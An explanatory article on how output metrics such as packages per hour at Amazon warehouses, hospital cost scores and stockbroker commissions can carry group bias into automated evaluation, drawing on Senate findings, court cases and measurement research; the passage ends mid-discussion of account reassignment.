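# How output metrics such as packages per second can carry bias into automated workplace evaluation

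## How a count of packages becomes a judgement of a worker

An output metric is a count of what a worker gets done in a given time, such as packages packed in an hour, calls answered or sales closed. Employers paid and judged people by how much they produced long before computers. Software can now keep this count all day, for every worker at once, from the scans and clicks the job already requires. A manager can rank everyone in a building without watching anyone work, and can warn, reward or dismiss people based on that ranking.

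A manager who warns a slow packer implies that the packer lacks skill or isn't trying. Skill and effort are a construct, meaning a quality the employer wants to judge but cannot observe directly. Packages per hour is a proxy metric, something easy to count that stands in for the construct. The count can fail to reflect a packer's skill and effort accurately. If this happens more often for women than for men, or for older workers than for younger ones, an employer can end up punishing a group for something other than bad work.

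### From scan to rate

Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses where workers store, pick and pack customers' orders, are an unusually well-documented example. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked at 16 different sites, and on long observation of three worker-run online forums. The fieldwork ran from 2020 to 2022 and most of the interviewees were in their twenties, so the study is good evidence of how the tracking works but weaker evidence of how a typical worker fares under it.

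A picker, who takes items off the shelves to fill orders, first logs in to a workstation or handheld scanner by scanning the barcode on the back of their badge. Every item, shelf and tote (a plastic bin) has a barcode too. Each scan adds a line to a log that records the worker, time, location, item and action. Software divides units by hours to get the worker's rate. It also calculates the time from one scan to the next, which workers call "scan to scan" and Amazon calls takt time, a term from manufacturing. A rate of 300 units an hour means one unit every 12 seconds on average, or about 0.083 units per second.

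A worker's rate also depends on which hours are counted. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that 15-minute breaks are included in the hours used to calculate it. In a hypothetical five-hour stretch with one such break and an expected rate of 300 units an hour, the worker would have to scan 1,500 units in four and three-quarter hours, or about 316 an hour.

Work without scans leaves no such record. Amazon's workers distinguish direct roles (receiving, stowing, picking and packing), which produce rates, from indirect ones, such as restocking stations or training new colleagues. Somebody has to enter a code by hand for indirect work, or the worker looks idle. A scan also doesn't prove that the physical work happened in the way the system assumes. One interviewee printed out the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned the printouts on the spot, which raised their pick rate considerably.

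Many workers can see their work rate as it changes, though some of those Cheon and Erickson interviewed had to work out for themselves that they were being tracked. Majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions described the displays in a December 2024 investigation, which drew on 135 worker interviews and on documents from workers and the company. They collected expected hourly rates of 220 to 350 for stowing items on shelves, 350 to 450 for picking, and up to 600 for sealing small parcels by machine. A message on one packer's screen gave her rate for the morning as 262.54 boxes an hour and ranked her eighth out of 63 people. Some sites have a "performance awareness kiosk" where workers can look up their units per hour and, on Thursdays, their percentile among their peers.

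Amazon disputes the Senate report, calling its information selective and outdated, and points out that the 135 people interviewed are a tiny part of a US workforce of more than 800,000. That is a fair objection to treating the interviews as a survey, but a weaker one to the parts of the report based on Amazon's own documents and letters, which supply much of what follows.

### From rate to warning

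A worker's log can lead to a warning if it shows a low rate, which Amazon documents as poor performance, or a gap in scanning, which it documents as misconduct.

Time off task is a gap in logged working time during which the system records no scan or other counted action. Amazon has changed its rule for how long a gap must last. In 2020 it told members of Congress that it started counting once five unplanned minutes had passed between scans. By 2024 it used "unknown idle time" for workers who were inactive at their station, or logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. "Time off task" then applied only to those with more than an hour of idle time in a shift. The workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed described thresholds between two and five minutes.

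Next, someone has to account for the gap. Workers call this "bridging" the dead time. The worker is cleared if the manager accepts that a conveyor stopped or a scanner logged itself out, but can otherwise get a warning. Several interviewees thought it helped to be on good terms with the manager, which suggests the process isn't entirely automatic.

Amazon (2023) guidance, posted online by the campaign group Foxglove, includes a template for the notice. The manager adds up the worker's off-task minutes for the day, then subtracts 12 for stand-up meetings and 17 for each paid break. A hypothetical worker with 90 off-task minutes and two paid breaks would have 44 minutes to explain (90 − 12 − 34). The template classes the behaviour as a breach of the standards of conduct, under a heading that includes "wasting time".

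The Senate staff found a case that followed much the same steps. On 22 December 2023 a worker had 48 minutes of unknown idle time between 7:30 and 12:10, and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager exempted 14 minutes and issued a first written warning for the other 34. Amazon had announced in 2021 that it would average time off task over a longer period, to get "more signal and less noise", yet the 2023 template and this warning both use a single day's total.

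A worker's rate is judged low by comparing it with either a target set in advance or the rates colleagues achieved. Amazon says it uses the second. After California fined the company under its law on warehouse quotas, a spokesperson said "We don't have fixed quotas" and that Amazon judges individuals over a long period against how the whole site's team is doing (Fortune, 2024). In December 2024 Amazon added that its expectations follow what a site's team is "actually accomplishing in any given week", adjusted for things like the season, and that it asks only for what the vast majority already manage.

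Amazon's lawyers had been more specific in a letter to the Senate committee that September, saying that the company compares each eligible worker's rate for the week with that of colleagues doing the same work at the same facility. Eligible workers are entry-level staff with at least five hours in the role that week and at least 160 hours in total. According to the committee's staff, the slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says the termination rate is very low. In 2020, workers in the slowest 5% could be disciplined only if their rate was also at or below half the expected rate. The staff could not establish whether this condition still applies, which makes a large difference to how many workers can be disciplined.

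California's labour commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, called the method a "peer-to-peer" system, in a statement that SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, quoted. She regards it as exactly what the state's law exists to prevent. The argument over the word "quota" can obscure how much the two sides agree on. Both describe a process that sets one worker's number against other people's. Numerical targets exist inside the buildings as well: the Senate staff obtained screenshots of an audit form on which the correct answers for a stower were 250 units an hour and 12 seconds between scans. (A steady 12 seconds would give 300 an hour, so the pair presumably allows about ten minutes in each hour for everything else.)

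The fullest description of the whole chain is an allegation. In *Fujishige v. Amazon.com Services LLC* (2024), a sex-discrimination suit by a former picker, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the policy as the plaintiff described it:

- Amazon expects roughly 300 units an hour, for example 306 when the items are mostly small and 297 when they are mostly medium-sized.
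- It combines units per hour, time off task and other, undisclosed factors into a "Productivity Score".
- Each week it ranks workers by that score and gives the bottom 5% a written warning, however well they did in absolute terms.
- Three productivity warnings within 12 months, or six warnings of any type, expose a worker to dismissal.

The judge granted a motion to dismiss, with leave to amend. Courts generally take the plaintiff's factual claims as true at that stage, so nobody had tested the description. Parts of it, especially the weekly comparison, fit what Amazon later told the Senate. Amazon's December 2024 statement mentions neither a combined score nor a three-warning rule.

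When Jeff Bezos was still chief executive, Business Insider reported that Amazon had a system that could dismiss workers automatically, and that the company had fired more than 300 people over productivity at one Baltimore site in a single year. According to later evidence, a manager is involved before a worker is sanctioned, but that manager may have little discretion. Low-level managers told the Senate staff that they had to audit the slowest workers every shift, and that their own bosses judged them partly on whether they had done so.

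Rewards play a smaller part. The staff heard of contests with prizes such as extra unpaid time off or vending machine coins, which appear to break an Amazon policy against gifts for units produced. Workers said a high rate didn't earn them a bonus or improve their chances of promotion.

### Where else employers use such counts

Any job that leaves a digital record of each finished unit can go through the same steps. A supermarket till can time-stamp every item a cashier scans, and a sales system can record who closed which deal. The Intercept (2021) reported package and stop counts in Amazon delivery work, and one worker said these rose substantially during their time there. Besides counting calls, call centres now use software to assess the tone and content of what agents say.

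Estimates of how common this is vary widely by country. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a survey in 2025 of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of them said their firm had at least one software tool for evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 35%, and in Japan it was 11%. This category includes tools that set targets or keep a leaderboard, and the software need not use AI. Across all six countries, adoption was 14% for tools that sanction poor performance, which come closest to the Amazon case, and 23% for tools that reward good performance.

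American workers report less monitoring than American managers do. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) cites two worker surveys. In a 2024 sample of 1,273 people, 37% reported regular productivity monitoring. In a much larger survey in early 2025, about 42% of employees reported at least some electronic monitoring of their performance, but only 12% said "a lot", and 17% weren't sure. These figures are compatible with the OECD's 90%, because a firm can own a tool and use it on only some of its staff, and monitoring workers is not the same as evaluating them. Some workers also don't know whether they are tracked. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees began to wonder about tracking only when managers told him his number in his first week.

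In the European Union, automated evaluation is rarer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on a survey of workers in every member state in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). Software allocates shifts for 24% of them and tasks for 21%. Other forms of algorithmic management, including automatic benchmarking and rewards, are much less frequent. Such evaluation is most common in finance, wholesale and retail, hotels and restaurants, and information technology. About 9% of EU workers have jobs that combine it with monitoring of their digital activity, mostly in offices, and another 2% are under every type of monitoring and algorithmic management in the survey. A European worker who is evaluated automatically is therefore quite likely to work in an office rather than a warehouse.

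### A neutral rule and an unequal result

In discrimination law, a rule is facially neutral if it applies to everyone alike and does not mention or use a protected characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability. A rule that anyone who averages below 300 packages an hour gets a warning is facially neutral.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A manager who excuses men's idle minutes but writes women up for the same gaps is doing this, even if the written rule is the same for both.

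Disparate impact occurs when a rule that appears neutral produces a much worse result for one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. If the 300 rule led to warnings for 4% of men and 12% of women (invented figures), that would be a disparate impact on women. European law has the similar idea of indirect discrimination. An unequal result does not by itself make a rule unlawful. The definition that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in the Amazon case also requires that the practice bear "no manifest relationship to job requirements", and an employer will argue that the number of packages a worker packs is directly related to the job.

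The manager's discretion over idle time leaves an obvious opening for disparate treatment. The case without a prejudiced manager is harder. Suppose the scanners work, nobody scans printouts, and the formula contains no information about sex, race, age or disability. Two pickers finish the week at 300 and 270 an hour, and both numbers are correct. What could still be unfair about warning the second picker?

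If one picker scans 300 items an hour and another scans 270, the rates show only that the second scanned 30 fewer items an hour. That picker may have been slower at the same work, or may have had bulkier items, a longer wait for help or a hotter aisle, and the recorded rate would be 270 in every case. American managers in the OECD survey commonly believed that automated management tools reduce bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

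## What an output count measures and what it leaves out

If we write a picker's rate as a sum, we can separate the causes of a low rate and see how many of them an employer removes by leaving sex, race, age and disability out of the formula.

### The parts of a rate

Suppose a worker's measured rate, R, has six parts, each in units per hour:

R = W + A + H + C + K + E

- W is the worker's own contribution: the rate their skill and effort would produce in circumstances typical of the site.
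- A is assignment, such as bulky or small items and a near or distant aisle.
- H is help, which includes training, a well-stocked station and a supervisor who comes quickly when something jams.
- C is conditions, such as heat and the state of the equipment.
- K is constraints that nobody logged, such as a pregnancy or an injury that makes bending slow.
- E is chance.

Every part after W is a gain or loss compared with the site's average, so someone with an ordinary assignment has an A of zero.

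A picker who handles 270 units an hour takes only about 1.3 seconds longer per unit than one who handles 300. Turning a bulky box round to find its barcode could account for the difference. In one made-up case, the slower picker's own contribution is also 300, but bulky items reduce their output by 15 units an hour, a badly stocked station by 6, a hot aisle by 5 and a sore back by 4, which leaves 270. In another, the picker's own contribution is 270 and nothing else affects their output. The log records 270 in both cases. Separating the picker's contribution from the other effects takes other records, such as item sizes and conveyor stoppages, and some statistics.

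The sum is a simplification, partly because hourly rates add up only approximately. One extra second per unit lowers a picker's rate from 300 units an hour to 277, and a second one lowers it only to 257. The parts also interact. If a conveyor stops for a tenth of the hour, a picker who would have done 300 units loses 30, while one who would have done 250 loses 25. Training also makes people more skilled, so this month's H can become next month's W.

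Now compare two groups. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the gap between the groups' average rates is the sum of the gaps in each part. If Δ means the men's average minus the women's, then:

ΔR = ΔW + ΔA + ΔH + ΔC + ΔK + ΔE

The table gives invented figures for a warehouse where two-thirds of the pickers are men and men and women are equally good at the job.

| Part of the rate | Men | Women | Gap |
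|---|---|---|---|
| Own contribution (W) | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Assignment (A) | +4 | −8 | 12 |
| Help (H) | +2 | −4 | 6 |
| Conditions (C) | +1 | −2 | 3 |
| Constraints (K) | +1 | −2 | 3 |
| Chance (E) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured rate (R) | 308 | 284 | 24 |

Suppose the software had once added b points to every man's score. The gap in scores would then have been ΔR + b. Deleting sex from the formula sets b to zero but leaves ΔR at 24, because the bulky items and the slow help affected the scans before the software calculated anything. If b had been −12, as a correction for the women's harder assignments, deleting it would have doubled the gap from 12 to 24.

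Some features of Amazon's system remove part of the problem. Comparing workers with colleagues in the same role at the same site removes differences between roles and between buildings, though not between aisles. Measuring over a longer period shrinks E. It also shrinks A if the site rotates people through easy and hard assignments. If the same people keep getting the bulky items, averaging over a longer period leaves their disadvantage in place and measures it more precisely.

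ΔW may not be zero, since men and women, or 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds, may really differ in how fast they pick. Groups with equal rates may also differ. If the women's own contribution in the table were 324, both groups would average 308, and the employer couldn't tell from those averages that the women were better.

### Contamination and deficiency

Personnel psychologists met this problem while studying whether hiring tests worked. They compared applicants' test scores with a measure, called a criterion, of how well the same people later did the job. By the middle of the twentieth century they had produced hundreds of such studies, but according to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), they had taken much greater care over the tests than over the criteria. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*,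 made the same complaint and set out the ways a criterion can go wrong.

SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American professional body for workplace psychologists, lists four kinds of bias adapted from their paper. Contamination means that a measure includes things unrelated to what it is meant to measure, and deficiency means that it leaves out things it should include. A measure can also have unequal units, as when raising output from 340 to 350 an hour takes far more skill than raising it from 240 to 250, or it can give its components the wrong weights. The combined "Productivity Score" alleged in the suit against Amazon could have this last bias.

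One measure can be both contaminated and deficient. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the example of grades from military training courses, which depend mostly on written tests. The grades are contaminated if they reward verbal ability more than the job does, and deficient if they leave out the equipment handling that the job requires.

Conveyor stoppages contaminate a warehouse picker's output count. A picker who handles a unit every 12 seconds while the belt is moving finishes 300 units in a full hour, but only 270 if the belt stops for six minutes. *Job Performance*, a chapter in a university textbook, makes the same point about piecework in general, saying that output depends on equipment and workflow, which individual workers mostly don't control.

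Now suppose the belt runs perfectly, and the picker spends those six minutes showing a new colleague how to clear a jam. The rate is 270 again, unless someone enters the code for indirect work. This time the count is deficient because it leaves out useful work. It also leaves out damage, but that omission favors the worker. A packer who packs 300 boxes an hour and breaks the contents of six scores higher than one who packs 290 and breaks nothing.

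To include this in the model, let U be the value of whatever the worker contributes that the count misses, converted into units per hour. It is positive for help given to others and negative for damage. The performance the employer wants to judge is then P = W + U, and the bias in the gap between two groups is:

ΔR − ΔP = ΔA + ΔH + ΔC + ΔK + ΔE − ΔU

A metric can therefore be biased against women simply because they do more of the helping, even if every item, aisle and conveyor is the same for everyone. Excluding belt stoppages from the count does not correct this bias, because U was never in the log.

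### A construct and its stand-in

Computer scientists who study fairness arrived at the same distinction decades later, mostly while working on software that predicts things about people. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes decisions using three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities that decision-makers would ideally use, such as a college applicant's potential. The observed space holds the measurements they actually have, such as exam results, and the decision space holds the outcomes. The paper calls a decision fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar outcomes.

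Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim to fairness rests on an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues formalise two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements preserve the real distances between people to within a small error. "We're all equal" means that groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying quality, so a large difference between their measurements must come from the measurement process. Some people adopt the second assumption as a policy, because they think group differences come from circumstances that people shouldn't be held responsible for. Treating people with similar measurements alike is fair under the first assumption, while giving groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination under the second. But if the groups differ in the underlying quality, equalising their outcomes discriminates against the group that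 has more of it.

Both assumptions appear in arguments about warehouse rates. A manager who reads 270 as "less skilled or not trying" assumes that A, H, C and K are negligible. A critic who takes the whole 24-unit gap as proof of bias assumes that ΔW is zero. If the employer keeps records of which items each worker got and whose conveyor stopped, neither has to rely on these assumptions.

Friedler and colleagues also define structural bias as distortion that is larger between groups than within them. If bulky items took 12 units an hour off every woman's rate, the ranking of the women among themselves would still be accurate, and only the comparison with men would be wrong. This is one reason managers who know their team well can believe the numbers are right.

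*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows vocabulary from the social sciences and begins with the example of height. Repeated measurements with a ruler contain errors, but if the errors are random, the average of the measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. These errors depend on gender, so averaging more reports doesn't bring the estimate closer to the true height.

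A good measure needs reliability, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, and construct validity, meaning that it captures the quality people use it to judge. Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree, and divide it into seven aspects. Applied to packages per hour, they lead to questions like these:

| Aspect of validity | Question about packages per hour |
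|---|---|
| Face | Do the rates look plausible to people who know the work? |
| Content | Does the count cover all of good work, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that are already known to be sound? |
| Discriminant | Does it track something it shouldn't, such as item size? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things outside the count, such as how someone does after moving to another aisle? |
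| Hypothesis | Does it support what people have good reason to believe, for instance that pickers get faster with practice? |
| Consequential | What happens to the workers and the workplace when managers act on it? |

Packages per hour passes the first of these easily, which may be why employers seldom consider the others. It can also be very reliable without being valid. For example, a picker who always works beside the slow conveyor will score close to 270 packages per hour every week.

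The example in their paper closest to warehouse work is the scoring of teachers. Many American school districts have used "value-added" models, which estimate how good a teacher is from changes in students' test results. Some of these scores are unreliable. One experienced New York teacher got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach also report research showing that one widely used model, EVAAS, consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white students, poorer students, English learners or students in special education. They think it far more likely that these scores reflect inequalities outside the teachers' control than that better teachers chose to work elsewhere. In the model above, that is a gap in A that looks like a gap in W.

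### When spending stood in for health

Strong evidence that an accurate, race-blind number can be badly biased comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that selects patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year in the United States. The research team had access that outsiders rarely get to the software's inputs and scores, the quantity the software predicted, and the patients' later health.

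The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. Its makers had deliberately excluded race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and the hospital used this prediction as a score for need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctor considered whether they should join.

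At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure and laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so the finding doesn't depend only on how doctors record diagnoses.

The software did predict spending well, though. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who tested the scores only against later spending would have found almost no bias.

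Costs reflected the care patients received, which could be less than the care they needed. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, jobs and childcare, along with distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, they conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

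To estimate the effect on places in the programme, a simulation replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by the number of chronic conditions, which is itself a stand-in.

They then trained three new models the same way on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label, the outcome each model learns to predict. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

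| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three are defensible ways to find patients who need help, and their accuracy is similar by the usual measures. But the choice among them can nearly double the share of Black patients.

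Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health and the test counted illnesses, but the reduction is still striking given that only the label changed.

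### What carries over to work

The same mechanism applies in warehouses. In both cases the number is correct and the formula ignores race, but circumstances affect how well the number reflects what it is meant to measure. A patient without transport has lower costs than their illness would suggest, and a picker beside a broken conveyor scans fewer items than their skill would suggest. The result about doctors is also a caution for employers who rely on a manager to review each low score, though it comes from one hospital and managers may behave differently. The finding of 26.3% more illness can't be used to estimate the size of a gap in warehouses.

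A warehouse wants packages shipped, whereas a hospital has no reason to want a patient to be expensive. Predicting costs was reasonable because the hospital programmes partly aim to save money, but spending was still only a sign of what the hospital cared about. A box is worth the same to the customer whoever packed it, so an employer can answer that it is buying output and isn't trying to measure skill. That answer justifies a bonus per box better than it justifies a warning for "wasting time", which is a claim about the person. The employer also has to account for the conveyor, because if the belt is what holds a station to 270, an equally good replacement will get 270 there too.

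Evidence is also harder to find at work. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with blood tests, but no similar test exists for effort.

### Choosing and checking a proxy

Organisations often end up with poor proxies because they are convenient. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists decide what a model should predict, found that they work with the data they have and adjust the target until it seems close enough to what they want to measure. They weigh validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and ease of reuse. Because a warehouse already has the scan data, packages per hour does better than most alternatives on all of these criteria except validity.

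*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes constructs that nobody can observe from those that could be measured but aren't, because of practical barriers. Effort is probably in the first category. Damage, help given to colleagues and minutes lost to a stopped belt are in the second, so an employer who leaves them out has made a choice. However, the paper warns that collecting more data can mean more surveillance of the people concerned, and warehouse workers are already heavily monitored.

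A biased count can enter a statistical model as the label, which the model learns to predict, or as one of the inputs. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) treats these as separate problems, label bias and measurement bias. Its example of measurement bias is using days worked in the past three years to measure job stability, which penalises women who took maternity leave. A picker's past rate would be an input to a model that predicts who will make a good supervisor, and a label for a model that learns from it which applicants to hire.

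In experiments on several datasets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels did the most harm when the other inputs revealed people's group membership. In two datasets where the inputs revealed little about it, even the most heavily biased labels produced no significant unfairness on the paper's measure. Removing inputs that reveal group membership can therefore help with a trained model, but it doesn't help with a simple ranking by packages per hour, because the biased number is itself the score.

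Replacing the label, as the hospital researchers did, doesn't guarantee a fair model either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that even a model trained on an unbiased label can give different scores to two applications that differ only in apparent gender.

A model can predict a flawed proxy very well, so checking its accuracy against that proxy won't show an employer that the proxy is flawed. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it should not be predicting, such as race. If the test can't show this, the developers have reason to reconsider whether they chose the right target. In a university admissions example, the test showed that the model predicted the intended outcomes better than it predicted gender,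 but couldn't establish the same for race. Coston stresses that a result like the one for race is inconclusive and doesn't prove the model invalid.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels in the hospital data from a sample of only 1,024 patients. But AEquity had alternative labels to compare, and an employer with only scan counts would have to collect other measures first.

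*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three conditions for the measure of need that evaluators compare a model with. The measure must not be calculated from the label or the data behind the label, must make sense to a clinician as a measure of need, and must come from outside the model's data pipeline. If no available measure qualifies, evaluators should treat the comparison as informative only and look for a better measure before passing or failing the model.

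Most of the measures a warehouse already has would not meet these conditions. Time off task comes from the same scans as the rate. A supervisor's rating is not independent if the supervisor has seen the worker's rate on a screen. SIOP explains contamination with nearly the same example, in which a boss who knows an employee's test score may let it influence their rating of the employee's work. An inspector who opened a random sample of boxes without knowing who packed them, or how fast, would probably meet the conditions. The inspection would detect the damage but not the six minutes spent helping a colleague.

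## The work a person is assigned

Suppose two pickers each need 8 seconds to find an item on a shelf, lift it out and scan it. One works in a zone where the next item is a 4-second walk away, and the other in a zone where it is a 10-second walk away. The first handles an item every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, and the second every 18 seconds, or 200 an hour. They are equally good at the job, but to reach 300 an hour the second picker would have to find, lift and scan each item in 2 seconds.

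Walking time can also hide a difference in skill. A slow picker in the near zone who spends 4 seconds walking and 12 seconds handling each item scores 225 items an hour, the same as a fast picker in the far zone who spends 10 seconds walking and 6 seconds handling each item.

Now suppose everyone needs 8 seconds per item, but men spend 70% of their hours in the near zone and women spend 40%. Their average rates are:

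- Men: 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 200 = 270
- Women: 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 200 = 240

The women's average is 30 units lower, although men and women in the same zone have identical rates. In the sum from the last section, ΔA is 30 and every other gap is zero. The 30 units equal the difference in near-zone time (0.3) times the difference between the zones' rates (100). An employer could remove the gap by rotating everyone evenly between the zones, or by comparing pickers only with others in the same zone.

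### How much assignments matter

The walking times in this example are realistic. The near-zone picker spends a third of the time walking and the far-zone picker spends 56%. *New Heuristics for Large-Scale Joint Order Selection, Allocation, Batching, and Picking* (2026) puts the average at around half and adds that most warehouses still pick by hand. *Solving the Joint Order Batching and Picker Routing Problem for Large Instances* (2020) gives 55% for travel, 15% for searching, 10% for retrieving items and 20% for paperwork and everything else. Both papers take their figures from older works, so the figures are best treated as rules of thumb, not new measurements. *Design and control of warehouse order picking* (de Koster, Le-Duc and Roodbergen, 2007), a standard review, calls travel "often the dominant component" but cites case studies in which other activities also took up a lot of time.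 *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) explains that pickers don't have to walk in buildings where machines bring the goods to them.

Batt and Gallino (2018), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured how walking distance affected picking time, using the timestamps of 2.4 million picks by 526 workers at an online clothing retailer's warehouse in California. The average pick took 49 seconds, and each extra foot of distance added 0.21 seconds, which is close to normal walking pace. Over the usual range of distances, from 20 to 192 feet, the expected time rose from 35 seconds to almost 75. A worker always assigned the longest of these walks would pick about 48 items an hour, compared with about 103 for a worker always assigned the shortest.

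Pick times fell by 4.2% each time a picker's experience doubled. Pickers got faster at finding the right garment once they reached the rack, but practice didn't reduce their walking time. Crowded racks slowed new workers much more than experienced ones. One more item per foot of rack slowed a novice by about 1.5 seconds and a veteran by about 0.2. An employer who sends new recruits to the fullest racks will therefore make them look even slower than their inexperience alone would.

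Assignments matter without much walking too. Sheveleva, Jones and Harris (2023), in *It does not matter how hard you work*, studied 540 people who transfer deliveries into storage at a British retailer's warehouse. They all had the same role and technology, and earned a bonus for output above a threshold. Across 2.6 million logged transactions, differences between products explained over half of the variation in speed, while lasting differences between workers explained about 12%. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive with easy products as with hard ones. The most productive workers were only 1.9 times as productive as the least productive. (Both comparisons set the 90th percentile against the 10th.)

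Those figures describe single transactions, whereas a weekly rate averages many of them. On the logarithmic scale the study uses, task difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.57, and workers' lasting productivity had one of 0.22. If each worker's tasks were drawn independently at random, the standard deviation of average difficulty over 200 tasks, roughly a week's work at this site, would be 0.57/√200, or 0.04. Chance differences in difficulty would therefore mostly average out within a week, leaving only persistent differences in assignments.

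How likely assignments are to create a lasting gap between groups depends on who hands out the work. A British retailer intended its allocation to be random, but managers worried that workers were trying to influence what the delivery drivers brought them. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* says that orders in many warehouses are assigned largely at random. In those warehouses, pick lists are unlikely to create a lasting gap unless the groups also consistently work in different zones or on different shifts.

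Some employers match work to people on purpose. *Data-driven warehouse optimization* (2015) used time-stamped records from a Finnish retailer to forecast how fast each picker would complete a batch, and found that assigning work by those forecasts raised productivity. However, forecasts based on past rates can also let a person's old assignments influence their new ones.

An employer with location data can adjust for how far each picker walks. ShipHero's *Picker Performance Dashboard*, a commercial tool, compares the time a picker spent on a batch with an estimate that includes walking distance. A score of 5 out of 10 means the picker took exactly the expected time. If the estimates were accurate, the 300-an-hour picker and the 200-an-hour picker would both score 5.

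### Who got the good accounts

The warehouse studies show that assignments can affect measured output more than the worker does. The most detailed evidence that one group gets worse assignments comes from stockbroking, where the output metric is commission.

In *Performance-Support Bias and the Gender Pay Gap among Stockbrokers*, Madden (2012) studied two large American brokerages, given the pseudonyms Melburn and Jones. After a two-year training period, brokers at both firms earned only commission. A preset formula gave each broker a percentage of the revenue from their sales, and the percentage rose with their annual total. The formula was the same for men and women, and managers couldn't change it.

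In 1995 the median woman at Melburn earned $88,975 and the median man $108,993, a gap of 18.4%. At Jones the gap was about 20%. After adjusting for experience, the gap at Melburn was 11.8%. At Jones it was 12.8% for brokers with 6 to 10 years' experience and 18.2% for those with 10 to 25 years.

Since pay followed sales, women must have been selling less. Either they were less effective at selling, for whatever reason, or their firms had given them less support. Madden calls the second possibility performance-support bias, meaning an unequal allocation of the assignments and help that affect measured performance. For a broker, this support includes a good office, an impressive job title, assistants, mentors, introductions to new customers, and the accounts that managers reassign when another broker leaves.

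The firms kept no usable records of most of this support, but they had to keep accurate records of accounts. Madden obtained data on more than a billion transactions from 1994 to 1996, which identified the broker in charge of each account and every change of broker. In 1995, 1,209 brokers with accounts to transfer left Melburn for jobs elsewhere, and 1,543 left Jones. Managers had to reassign those accounts immediately. Madden excluded the accounts of brokers who had retired, died or become disabled, because the departing broker often influences who gets them.

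The first test compared men's and women's chances of receiving any of these accounts, and the quality of the accounts they received.

| | Melburn | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Men who received an account | 59.3% | 38.9% |
| Women who received an account | 54.8% | 40.1% |
| Past commissions on the accounts women received | Lower than men's | Lower than men's |
| Total assets in the accounts women received | No significant difference | Lower than men's |

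The difference in the likelihood of receiving an account was statistically significant at Melburn, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but not at Jones. Individual accounts given to women at Melburn tended to hold more money but produce less commission. Madden suggests that they belonged to more cautious clients, who trade less. A broker whose pay depends on trading would earn less from such an account, even though its size makes it look like a generous assignment.

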